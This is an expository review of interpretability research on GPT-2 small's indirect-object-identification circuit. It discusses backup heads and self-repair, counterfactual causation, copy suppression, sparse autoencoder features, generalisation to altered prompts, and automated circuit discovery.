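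An experimenter who only turns a part on or off cannot distinguish the two accounts, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of a part's signal in steps. A strength *λ* of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is halfway between the signals for two opposite answers, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. A switch would stay flat and then jump. They found that a later part's contribution *E* instead followed a nearly straight line:

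*E*(*λ*) = own + *γλ*

Here "own" is what the part contributes when the signal is neutral, and *γ* is how strongly its contribution depends on the signal. A counterweight is a part with negative *γ*. For example, a hypothetical head with own = 0.3 and *γ* = −0.2 contributes 0.1 in the normal run, 0.3 when the signal is neutral and 0.5 when the signal is reversed. An experimenter who compared only the normal and neutral runs would report that the head had become active.

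Most of their evidence comes from a different task, in which four larger models judged whether statements were true. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach fitted the law, all of them counterweights.

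This account fits several facts about the backups. They already contribute 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model, and Gong and colleagues found that the backups responded more strongly as more name movers were removed. But three of the ten IOI heads did not fit the law, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some other smooth curve might fit as well as a line. Their claim that self-repair has a single explanation also goes beyond their evidence, which comes mainly from one task.

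*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tested backup heads in Pythia-410M by removing ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text, one at a time. The backup response again grew gradually. A second experiment left the retrieval heads on and cut only their direct input to selected backup heads. The backups' contribution hardly changed, though it should have changed as much as when the heads were removed if the backups were simply reacting to that input. At least in this model, the backups must depend on the retrieval heads by some less direct route.

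### Preemption and overdetermination

Philosophers studied causes that have backups long before researchers began ablating attention heads. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that most interpretability experiments assume a counterfactual theory of causation. In David Lewis's 1973 version, an event *E* depends causally on *C* if *E* would have happened had *C* happened and would not have happened had *C* not happened. Ablation tests the second condition by removing *C* and checking whether *E* still happens.

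The test fails if something else would have produced *E* anyway. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit it at the same moment, and either would have been enough to break it, the breakage is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's gets there, her throw preempts his. In both cases the bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, so the test wrongly implies that her throw did not matter.

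Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption and argues that experiments on one component at a time will systematically miss causes of this kind. An experimenter finds the backup cause only after removing the one that normally acts. Wang and colleagues needed only one experiment to do this because they already knew which three heads to remove. Without that knowledge, an experimenter would have 487,344 possible sets of three to test among 144 heads.

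Mueller expects a simple ablation to find the active cause and miss only the backup. In GPT-2 small, it could easily have missed both, since removing all three name movers together lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Path patching found the name movers because it prevents other heads from compensating.

Mueller answers two objections. The first is that researchers can acceptably miss a few causes when there are so many to search. Mueller replies that the omissions would not be random, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and researchers would miss the more redundant kinds more often. The second objection is that Lewis's problem arises for events that either happen or don't, whereas a head's contribution is a matter of degree. Mueller replies that researchers turn degrees back into a yes or no when they apply a cut-off and draw a diagram. The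 2% threshold for the backup class is one such cut-off.

The objection about degrees is stronger than Mueller allows, at least for IOI. Billy's rock contributes nothing if it arrives late, but most of the backups contribute something to the right answer on an ordinary prompt, so they act partly as joint causes and partly as reserves. Head 11.2 is the closest to pure preemption, because it normally pushes the output towards the subject's name. Mueller also concedes that nobody has demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components cause the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each can still be detected individually.

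Researchers should test combinations of components and switch parts on as well as off. Rushing and Nanda came close to switching the backup heads on by giving them the name movers' usual input. Their experiment revealed an ability that no experiment on the intact model had shown in 2022.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for the output belongs to the component that acts in the intact network or to those that compensate when it is ablated. They suggest using the theory of actual causality, which concerns what caused an outcome on a particular occasion. On that approach, the name movers are mostly responsible for the output "Mary" in the normal run, regardless of what would have happened without them.

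### Genes without a visible effect

Biologists have the same difficulty with genes. They knock out a gene they have good reason to think is important, and sometimes the organism shows no visible change because other genes or pathways compensate. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell used such cases against James Woodward's account of causal explanation. In *What Is a Mechanism?*, Woodward (2002) requires the parts of a mechanism to be modular, which means it must be possible in principle to change one part's behaviour independently of the others. Mitchell objected that this is impossible if the rest of the organism reorganises itself around the missing gene. The knockout then shows how the reorganised system works, which may differ from how the normal one works.

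Her objection applies to the IOI circuit. If removing the name movers changes what six other heads write, the damaged model is a different system from the one Wang and colleagues wanted to explain.

Philosophers have answered Mitchell in several ways. Strand and Oftedal (2013), in *Causation and counterfactual dependence in robust biological systems*, propose changing the resolution of the causal model. A gene that makes no difference to the visible organism may still make a difference to some process inside it. The same approach works for GPT-2 small. Removing the name movers changes almost nothing in the final answer, but among the individual heads, three contributions disappear and several others grow.

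Another reply is that organisms usually stay stable through feedback, as a thermostat keeps a room warm when someone opens a window. Each part still follows the same rule and only its inputs have changed, so modularity still holds. GPT-2 small has no feedback within the computation of a single word, since information only moves forward through the layers, but the rest of the reply fits it well. Ablating head 9.9 changes none of the model's weights. Head 10.10 applies the same matrices as before, and its output changes because its input vector is different.

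The network is therefore perfectly modular, but the description of it may not be. "The backup heads do not normally write the answer" is true only while the name movers are working, whereas "The backup heads write more of the answer when the name movers write less" would hold before and after the knockout. Woodward's requirement is thus a reason to prefer explanations of the second kind, and Ahmad and colleagues try to provide one with their straight lines.

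In *Mechanistic Explanation*, Woodward accepts that modularity has limits. He agrees with the philosopher John Dupré that many biological systems plausibly need less machine-like explanations. It is less obvious that a transformer needs them, because anyone can intervene on any part of it and record every consequence.

### Producing the answer and withstanding damage

A defender of the three-step summary can argue that the backup heads do not make it false. The summary describes how the model completes sentences under ordinary conditions, when no heads have been removed and the backup heads do little.

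This defence works for the three steps but less well for the list of heads. The backups' combined contribution reaches 1.68 after the knockout, but the 0.57 they contribute before it is already more than a fifth the size of the whole logit difference, so some of them act even when no other head has failed. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, and counting them as such would add heads to the final step, "output the remaining name", without changing its wording.

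The opposite argument is that an explanation has to hold up under intervention, since interventions are the evidence for it. Gong and colleagues argue that a circuit can be faithful to the intact model but become incomplete under the ablation that tests it. They measured how differently the circuit and the model respond to losing the name movers. The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 for the documented circuit, and 0.24 for the circuit without backups with the eight heads from their own ranking added.

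These numbers are evidence that the circuit poorly predicts what happens when the model is damaged. They are weaker evidence against the name mover label, because the path patching used to assign that label did not let the backup heads respond. Rushing and Nanda also caution that some of the apparent repair may be a side effect of the unnatural states that ablation creates, as the rescaling of the final vector seems to be.

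One argument is about how GPT-2 small produces "Mary" on an ordinary prompt, and the other is about why it still does so after losing its name movers. The three steps answer only the first question, mainly by showing that the name movers attend to Mary's name and copy it. A reader who thinks the steps answer both will wrongly predict the result of the simplest test, which is to remove the heads that carry out the last step.

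Whether a person could also survey an explanation of the robustness depends on which account of self-repair is right. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the explanation needs one more sentence (later heads add more when the name movers add less) and one slope for each head. If self-repair is as irregular as Rushing and Nanda found on ordinary text, that sentence would be true only on average, and one would still have to run the model to predict how it makes up for a missing head on a particular prompt.

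## Whether the class labels hold under closer study and on new prompts

The label "backup name mover" describes what eight heads do on one kind of prompt after researchers remove three other heads. The remaining labels also come mostly from experiments on IOI prompts, so they could be just as narrow. Some researchers have since studied individual heads more closely, often on ordinary text. Others have changed the prompts so that the three steps should no longer give the right answer.

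### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues called heads 10.7 and 11.10 negative name movers because they lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on a replica of GPT-2's training text and found that its main job is not specific to names. It stops the model from repeating words:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a word that is already in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
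2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights support this account. The researchers passed each token in the vocabulary through the head's value and output matrices. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits the resulting output lowered most. They also gave the head a query representing the prediction of one token. For 95.7% of tokens, the predicted token itself received the highest attention score.

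Those tests are artificial, because a real position in the residual stream holds much more than one token. McDougall and colleagues therefore also ran the head on ordinary text with everything except copy suppression removed. It could read only from the 5% of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly, and it could only lower the logits of the words it read. They measured how far this moved the model's output probabilities from their normal values, using a standard measure called KL divergence (*D*):

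share explained = 1 − *D*(only copy suppression left) / *D*(head's direct effect averaged out)

The account explained 76.9% of the head's effect, rising to 88.1% on the 1% of the text where the head mattered most. Most of the unexplained effect comes from the head's output, since restricting only the output kept 81.1% of the effect, while restricting only the attention kept 95.2%. The account also does not specify exactly when the head suppresses a word, or how strongly.

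On the Mary and John sentence, the name movers in layer 9 are already predicting "Mary" when head 10.7 runs, so it attends to "Mary" and lowers that logit. The label "negative name mover" is therefore accurate for IOI prompts, but it wrongly suggests that GPT-2 small has a special part for lowering the logit of the right name. The new description also makes it less puzzling that the head lowers the right answer's logit, since suppressing a word that earlier parts favour often helps on ordinary text, even though it hurts on IOI prompts.

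The 2022 team guessed that these heads help the model hedge. McDougall and colleagues found some support for this when removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turned the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. But they caution that hedging may be a side effect of suppressing naive copying, not the reason the head formed.

Copy suppression also explains part of the recovery after the name movers are removed, because there is then less of a prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on IOI prompts to heads 10.7 and 11.10 together. The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and they raise the logit of the names they attend to.

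In this case, closer study changed the label but left the two heads in the same class. It also made the explanation easier to survey, since "suppresses words the model is about to repeat" is about as short as the old description and applies to far more text.

### Before or after "and"

The S-inhibition heads rely mostly on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but the 2022 team could not say what the signal was, and Nanda had put it on his list of open questions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed an answer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Ideally, a person can tell what each feature means from the texts that activate it. In symbols, the combined output *z* of the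 12 heads in a layer becomes

*z* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>* + *b* + error

where the *d<sub>i</sub>* are the features, *b* is a constant, and most of the strengths *f<sub>i</sub>* are zero on any one input.

The researchers applied this to layer 5, which contains the induction head 5.5, at the second mention of the subject. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the mean logit difference by more than 0.2 when switched off. All three respond to a repeated word, and which of them responds depends on whether the earlier mention came before or after "and". One matters most when the earlier mention came after "and", as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The other two matter most on BABA prompts, where the subject's name comes before "and".

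A feature's meaning is a person's reading of some example texts, so Kissane and colleagues also tested the idea without the autoencoder. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. On their scale, 100% is the normal logit difference and 0% is what remains when these outputs are set to zero.

| Change to the prompt that supplied the outputs | Logit difference kept |
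|---|---|
| New names, an extra opening, and extra words between the two mentions of the subject | 93% |
| "plus" in place of "and" | 67.8% |
| "with" | 46.9% |
| "alongside" | 43.6% |
| A comma | 34.5% |
| "besides" | 33.2% |
| "including" | 28.9% |

The prompts in the top row kept the repeated name on the same side of "and" but changed almost everything else, and they did little damage. Changing only the word "and" did much more damage. This counts against the 2022 suggestion that the signal encodes the distance between the two mentions of the name, because the extra words in the top-row prompts changed that distance. The 2022 experiment kept both the distance and the name's position relative to "and" the same, so it could not separate their effects.

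Kissane and colleagues go too far when they suggest that "and" alone determines the signal. Every replacement for "and" preserved more than a quarter of the logit difference, and "plus" preserved two-thirds. Words close to "and" in meaning may partly substitute for it, or some of the signal may not depend on a joining word. The experiment altered the output of only two layers, so it is not evidence that GPT-2 small fails on sentences about "John alongside Mary".

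The finer account also suggests that the label "S-inhibition" fits one order of names better than the other. The researchers followed one route, from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query of name mover 9.9, and examined how it affects attention to the name after "and". In the Mary and John sentence, the route carries the information that the repeated name came after "and", which lowers the name mover's attention to "John". If the sentence begins "When John and Mary", the route carries the information that the repeated name came before "and", which raises attention to "Mary". Kissane and colleagues call the second effect IO-boosting.

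Eight pairs of features explain 62% of the variation in this part of the attention score over 100 prompts. This result covers only one route, and the other S-inhibition heads may behave differently. But where the result holds, "remove the repeated name" poorly describes what happens on BABA prompts, because the head directs attention towards the name to keep. This may partly explain why the circuit matches the model better in one name order than in the other.

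### Heads with more than one job

Kissane and colleagues also inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. For only 14 heads were all ten features clearly related, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs. Their notes include several heads from the IOI circuit:

| Head | Class in the IOI circuit | What its main features respond to |
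|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | Repeated tokens (eight of the ten features) |
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | The word "of" (the top six features) |
| 4.11 | Previous token | The preceding token (all ten features) |
| 6.9 | Induction | Repeated sequences |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | Phrases of reasoning, such as "just because" and "at least" |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | Digits to copy, and the ends of web links |

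The labels of heads 3.0, 4.11 and 6.9 also fit what those heads do outside the IOI task, but the main features of the other three heads have no obvious connection with those heads' labels. To check 10.2 without relying on the autoencoder, the researchers wrote prompts that required copying a digit and others that required completing a web link, then ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating 10.2 reduced performance the most on both kinds of prompt.

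These findings do not show that 7.9 or 10.2 is misclassified. The 2022 team classified 7.9 by the effect of patching it on IOI prompts, and that result holds whatever the head does elsewhere. The inspection was also rough, as the researchers acknowledge, because ten features are few and the method of ranking them is imperfect. But a reader who takes "S-inhibition head" to describe the head's general function will be wrong about most of what 7.9 does.

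Closer study can also explain why a head is absent from the circuit. Wang and colleagues left out 5.1, another induction head in layer 5. Kissane and colleagues found that 5.1 mostly needs at least two matching tokens in a row. On random sequences, its average attention to the token that should come next rises from below 0.3 to above 0.7 once two tokens in a row match, while 5.5's is already at 0.7 after one. In the Mary and John sentence, only "John" repeats, which would explain why 5.5 is useful there and 5.1 is not.

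### Sentences that repeat both names

A good explanation should also predict what GPT-2 small does on sentences that nobody used to find the circuit. If the model identifies the subject by its repeated name, then repeating the indirect object's name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this themselves by adding a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", between the introduction of the two people and the gift. In control prompts, the added sentence mentioned the subject instead.

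| Prompts | Mean logit difference | Mean probability of the right name | Prompts where the wrong name scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

Repeating the indirect object multiplied the errors by more than 30. Errors fell slightly in the control, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase. The team admits that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. Anyone who had read only the three steps could certainly have written them, so they are not evidence that the list of 26 heads is useful.

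The result also only partly supports the three steps. A model that followed them would remove both repeated names and have none left to output, and if it then guessed, it would be wrong about half the time. The grammatical rule, which outputs the name that is not the subject of the last clause, would still be right every time. GPT-2 small's error rate falls between the two. The three steps correctly predict that the model will do worse, but they don't explain how it still prefers the right name on three-quarters of the prompts.

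In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) examined the model's internals to find the reason. They wrote 200 similar prompts that mention Mary twice and 200 that mention her three times. The model preferred "Mary" on average in both sets, though it should have answered "John" in the second if it simply suppressed the most frequent name.

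They state that the model prefers the right name about 89% of the time when Mary occurs twice. This looks like a conversion of the mean logit difference of 2.12, not a count of prompts:

1 / (1 + e<sup>−2.12</sup>) ≈ 0.89

This figure is the correct name's share of the probability given to the two names on a typical prompt. It should not be compared with the 2022 error rate of 23.4%, which is the percentage of prompts the model got wrong.

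The researchers then ran the 2022 circuit by itself on the new prompts. It should have struggled more than the full model did, but it did better:

| Mentions of Mary | Full model | 2022 circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

(All figures are mean logit differences.)

The 2022 circuit succeeds on prompts that repeat both names because of how experimenters run it. They leave the duplicate token and induction heads on only at the second "John" and replace their output everywhere else with averages. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive a signal that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is, and the name movers attend to "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the position of the second "John". S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second mentions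 of the two names in the full model, but more than twice as much to John's in the circuit.

The experimenter supplies part of the answer by choosing the positions at which the heads stay on. Nobody could have noticed this on ordinary IOI prompts, where only one name is repeated. This is another reason to distrust a circuit's high score on the prompts used to find it.

Nainani and colleagues next repeated the 2022 search on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads in the same classes, and no others with a substantial effect. The circuit needed only extra connections, which let the duplicate token and previous token heads also respond to the later mentions of Mary. They counted 110 connections in the original circuit, using a much coarser method than the one that gives 1,041 for the full diagram. They added 10 connections for prompts with two mentions of Mary and 20 for prompts with three.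 With these additions, the circuit's logit difference was a little over three-quarters of the model's in both cases.

The conclusion that the circuit "generalizes surprisingly well" is true of the list of heads. If generalising means matching the model, the unmodified circuit does not generalise, because its logit difference is 2.6 times too large on prompts that mention Mary three times. The three steps describe the model's behaviour on these prompts less well than the list does. The model detects that both names are repeated, suppresses each to some degree, and still tends to output the right one. "Weaken" would therefore be more accurate than "remove" in the second step, but a reader could then no longer tell from the steps which name the model will output.

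How the model chooses between the names is still unclear. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to the second "John" even in the full model, which probably helps it choose. The order of the names also matters. In prompts that mention Mary twice, the model's mean logit difference is 2.83 when her name comes first and 1.20 when John's does. The researchers point to previous token head 2.2, which attends about twice as strongly to whichever name comes first.

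This observation is hard to reconcile with head 2.2's role in the circuit. The head's record helps an induction head detect that a name has been repeated, so a stronger record for Mary should make the model suppress "Mary" more and do worse when Mary comes first. Instead, the model does better. Nainani and colleagues leave the details to future work.

### Another task and other models

If the classes describe something general about the model, the same heads should do similar work in other tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* tested this with questions about coloured objects. Each prompt gives one worked example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 small does poorly on this task, so the researchers used GPT-2 medium.

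They first had to find the IOI circuit again in the larger model, GPT-2 medium. All the parts that the 2022 team had described were there, but the negative mover head, 19.1, helps the model choose correctly, because it attends only to the second mention of the subject and lowers that name's logit. It had a larger effect on the logit difference than any other head. The same label therefore covers a head that hurts performance in the small model and one that helps in the medium model. McDougall and colleagues also ran one of their weight tests on GPT-2 medium, and the two heads that best fitted copy suppression were among the three that worked most strongly against the right name on IOI prompts.

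The two tasks turned out to use mostly the same heads. When the researchers kept the most important 2% of heads at each stage, they had 32 in all:

- 25 heads matter for both tasks, including the most important heads that copy the answer.
- Four matter only for IOI. They are three inhibition heads and the negative mover.
- Three matter only for colours. The researchers call them content gatherer heads, because they collect information from the question and tell the mover heads where to look.

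The overlap is 25 of 32, or 78%, though the researchers say they know of no exact way to measure overlap. Two circuits need not overlap this much. A circuit that others had found in GPT-2 small for comparing years or other numbers shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit.

GPT-2 medium always answers the colour question with one of the three colours but gets it right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads are active on these prompts, but without a repeated colour to single out, they spread their signal across all the colours. When the researchers adjusted four heads so that this part of the circuit behaved as it does on IOI prompts, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads also changed as expected from the IOI circuit.

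This experiment is some of the best evidence for the class descriptions, because the researchers used what they had learned from one task to predict the effect of an intervention on another. As a proof of concept, it shows what the inhibition heads can do with a useful signal, but it doesn't show that the model can produce such a signal on colour questions.

Reuse supports a label only if a head does the same job each time. The mover heads copy names in one task and colours in the other, so "mover" fits both. Head 10.2 in GPT-2 small helps copy digits and complete web links, so a researcher who learned that it was important to a new task would not know which job it was doing there. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which reviews the studies of altered prompts and coloured objects, concludes that researchers should presume neither reuse nor failure in a new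 setting.

Which heads belong to a class can also change during training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* followed the IOI circuit through training in models of different sizes. Individual heads sometimes gained or lost a role, even late in training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models used more components in their circuits, and the set of components changed less.

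A statement such as "9.9 is a name mover" may therefore be true only of one model at one point in training, while "some heads copy the name that others have not suppressed" holds more widely. However, the study assigned heads to classes using tests based on the 2022 ones, such as the copy score. It could show that different heads came to pass those tests, but it would not easily reveal a role that the 2022 team had missed. Its evidence that the algorithm persists therefore depends on how good the original description was.

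### Which name, or any name at all

Some experiments on altered prompts measure something other than the circuit, though they can be mistaken for tests of it. In the 2026 audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi, for example, GPT-2 small got 79.7% of prompts right, but they counted a success only if the model ranked the right name above every other word. The 2022 figure of 99.3% is the share of prompts on which the model ranked the right name above the other name. If the right name is "Mary" and GPT-2 small ranks "the" first, "Mary" second and "John" third, the prompt is a success by the 2022 measure but a failure by the audit's.

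Such cases could easily account for the gap. The right name's mean probability in 2022 was only 49%, so another word must often have been nearly as probable. The audit does not report which wrong words the model produced. Most of the failures were on prompts in which the gift was "the keys", where the wrong word was plausibly "the", because "the keys to the" is a common phrase. If so, GPT-2 small may have favored Mary over John by as much on these prompts as on any others. Scoring the same 300 prompts by the two-name comparison would show whether it did.

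Moghadasi and Ghaderi first considered a different explanation, that the model was confusing house keys with encryption keys and that this disrupted its choice of name. They had used a sparse autoencoder to look for features in layer 8 that were more active when the model failed. An automatic labeller had described the strongest one as concerning cryptographic keys. Its mean activation was 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on successful ones, so the explanation seemed plausible.

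This short, satisfying explanation failed the researchers' own checks. When they removed the feature, the model got two of the 45 keys prompts right instead of three. When they redrew the prompts with other random seeds, the failures on keys persisted in all five draws, but this feature was the strongest correlate in only one. They also tried to predict failures from the 100 most informative features and then from the model's raw vector of 768 numbers. Both predictions ranked a failed prompt above a successful one about 93% of the time, so the features gave the researchers something to name but didn't improve prediction.

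The "and" features also have a readable label and are active on the relevant prompts. Their label is better supported because Kissane and colleagues changed the model's internal vectors and got the predicted result, including in experiments that did not use the autoencoder.

The difference in scoring also limits what anyone can claim for the circuit. The 26 heads account for the choice between the two names but not for whether a name comes next at all. A reader who thinks the three steps explain how the model completes the sentence will expect the first word to be "Mary" almost every time. By the audit's stricter count, that happened on 80 to 86% of prompts, depending on the draw.

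### Whether the classes survive

If each class is meant to be a kind of component, the later findings count against most of the seven classes. On ordinary text, head 7.9 responds to phrases of reasoning. Head 10.2 has two other functions, and head 10.7 suppresses words that are not names. Labels such as "previous token head" hold up better because they don't refer to names and the 2022 team had already tested them on random text.

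It is more sensible to read a class as a role in one task, since the 2022 team collected most of its evidence on a single task. On that reading, the later findings mostly correct how the classes were described. Researchers who searched again on altered prompts put the same heads in the same classes, and researchers who changed the model found other heads in the same roles. The labels are then true but less informative, because a reader can't use them to predict what a head does outside IOI.

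The corrections can still fit into a short account of an ordinary prompt:

1. At the second mention of a name, the model records whether the first mention came before or after "and".
2. At the end of the prompt, this information turns the name movers away from the name after "and", or towards it.
3. The name movers copy the name they attend to most.
4. Other heads partly suppress the name that is about to come out.

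This version is almost as easy to hold in mind as the 2022 summary, and each part matches an experiment more closely. It is still a simplification, since it leaves out the token signal and relies on a single route for the second step. It is also less general, because it applies only where "and" joins the two names, while the 2022 steps seem to apply to any sentence with one repeated name. Readers may find it less satisfying, even though it is more accurate, because it is less like the way a person would solve the puzzle.

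A case for dropping the classes altogether would have to be based on features. If most heads do several jobs, an explanation in terms of features might group the model's work differently and split or merge some of the seven classes. Nobody can yet build that explanation with the autoencoders that Kissane and colleagues trained. The autoencoders reproduce the outputs of layers 1 to 6 well enough for IOI, but they lose too much in layer 0 and from layer 7 onwards, where all the S-inhibition heads and name movers are.

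## Rival circuits for the same behaviour

The corrected account of the circuit fits into four sentences, but two problems could still undermine it. An accurate circuit may need thousands of connections, so that the four sentences leave out more than anyone could survey. Several circuits may also fit the same experiments equally well, and a reader who surveyed one would then have no reason to prefer it to the others. The evidence on circuit size comes from GPT-2 small itself, but most of the evidence on whether several circuits fit equally well comes from much smaller networks.

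### Automated search

Wang and colleagues chose by hand which routes to patch. Later researchers treat the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and a connection wherever one part's output can feed into another, and let a program choose the routes. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, counting each head's queries, keys and values separately.

ACDC (automated circuit discovery) comes from the 2023 paper that counted 1,041 connections in the hand-made circuit. The program starts at the output and works backwards. At each connection, it substitutes the value from an altered prompt and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. If they change by less than a chosen threshold, it permanently deletes the connection. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. The search is slow because it tests each connection separately.

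Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. For a connection from part *u* to part *v*, the estimated change in the logit difference *Y* is

effect ≈ (*u*'s output on the altered prompt − *u*'s output on the real prompt) · ∂*Y*/∂(*v*'s input)

The last term is the slope, or how fast *Y* changes as *v*'s input changes. The calculation takes two forward runs and one backward run of the model, but it assumes that *Y* changes in a straight line. Suppose *Y* rises one-for-one with a signal until the signal reaches 1 and then stays flat, and that the signal is 2 on the real prompt and 0 on the altered one. At 2 the slope is 0, so the estimated effect is also 0, though the true change is 1. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the two prompts. Here the slope is 1 for half the distance and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5,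 and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the true change of 1.

Edge pruning gives every connection an adjustable strength between 0 (the altered value) and 1 (the real value). It trains all the strengths together, with a penalty for each connection that stays on. This joint training can in principle account for connections that substitute for each other, which scoring each connection separately would miss.

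Overlap with the 2022 circuit is an unreliable way to judge these programs. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* cites earlier work in which circuits overlapped heavily with a reference circuit and still failed to reproduce the behaviour. The programs also look for a different kind of circuit. Miller and colleagues point out that ACDC tests connections at all token positions at once, whereas the 2022 circuit assigns each head to one position. The result also depends on the scoring rule. A search that ranks connections by the size of their effect, whatever its direction, can keep those of the negative name movers, while one that rewards a high logit difference will tend to drop them. Two programs can therefore return different circuits for the same model, GPT-2 small.

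### How size grows with accuracy

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* ranked all 32,491 connections by attribution patching with integrated gradients. It then kept the top 1, 2, 4 and so on, and measured how well each set did the IOI task by itself. The study compared a standard model with a "robust" one, which its author had trained to withstand small disturbances to its word vectors.

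| Connections kept | Share of the graph | Score, standard model | Score, robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.2% | −46% | −53% |
| 256 | 0.8% | 32% | 20% |
| 512 | 1.6% | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 6.2% | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 12.3% | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 24.6% | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 49.2% | 98% | 99% |

The standard model first reaches 85% with 1,000 connections, 90% with 4,000 and 95% with 16,000. The study tested no sizes between 8,000 and 16,000, so the 95% threshold lies somewhere in that range, which is between a quarter and a half of the graph.

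The standard model is the GPT-2 small from the 2022 paper, trained on another billion tokens of web text. Its accuracy on the two-name comparison hardly changed (99.6%, against 99.7% before), so the circuit is probably similar, but the study did not include this search on the original model.

The test also differs from the one in 2022. Wang and colleagues let all the MLPs run as usual, but this test discards any connection to or from an MLP that isn't in the circuit. They replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with neutral averages, whereas this test gives the discarded connections values from a prompt with the two names swapped, which push the model towards the wrong name. Both changes make the test harder, so the circuit probably has to be larger to pass.

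It is less clear whether the percentages mean the same thing. The study defines its score as

*F*(*k*) = (*Y*(circuit) − *Y*(swapped)) / (*Y*(model) − *Y*(swapped))

where *k* is the number of connections kept and *Y*(swapped) is the logit difference when every connection carries swapped values. A circuit with a single connection should then score about 0%, but the reported score is −97%. Dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's, as in 2022, would give roughly that, because a model that receives the swapped names prefers the wrong one about as strongly as it normally prefers the right one. If the study did use this simpler ratio, its 87% is on the same scale as the 87% from 2022. If it used the printed formula, a score of 85% would correspond to only about 70% of the model's logit difference.

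On either reading, further gains in accuracy require many more connections. Going from 1,000 to 8,000 connections raises the standard model's score by only four percentage points. This fits Variengien's guess, made after his causal scrubbing experiments, that the missing part of the explanation consists of many small contributions.

The results are no better for very small circuits. A patient person could check 64 connections one at a time, but with only the top 64 the model scores the wrong name above the right one. The study suggests that the ranking is partly to blame, since sorting connections by the absolute size of their effect lets in some that work against the right answer. The counts are what one search method needed, and a better ranking might find a smaller circuit that works.

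The automated circuit has 1,000 connections, about as many as the 1,041 in the hand-made one. Nobody could hold either list in mind. The hand-made circuit is surveyable only because its connections form a few bundles between seven classes. The automated circuit is a ranked list without such bundles, so someone still has to find them, which gets harder as the list grows.

The robust model needs only 1,000 connections for 90% and 2,000 for 95%, though its accuracy on IOI is almost identical (99.4%). The same pattern appeared in all four robust models that met the study's criteria, and also with different training text. The size of an accurate circuit therefore depends on the model's weights as well as the task. IOI may have a short explanation in one model and a long one in another that gives nearly the same answers.

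### Three heads that switch the answer

He and colleagues asked a narrower question and got a much smaller circuit. They took pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, so that "Mary" is right for one and "John" for the other. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced the outputs of a few heads at the last word with those heads' outputs on the other prompt, and checked whether the model's preference switched. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the preference switched on more than 90% of pairs.

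GPT-2 small needs three heads, since no single head or pair among its 144 is enough. Of all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads, tested on 2,048 pairs of prompts, only one set of three passed. In each of five models with the same architecture but different random starting weights, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads passed.

This is the best evidence against there being many equally good rival circuits in GPT-2 small. But it concerns heads at one position, and the set is unique only at the smallest size. The three heads are also sufficient only to switch the answer while the rest of the model keeps running. Earlier heads still detect the repetition, and later ones can still write the name. The 2022 team had already reversed the model's preference by swapping the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads, and did not conclude that these heads do the whole task.

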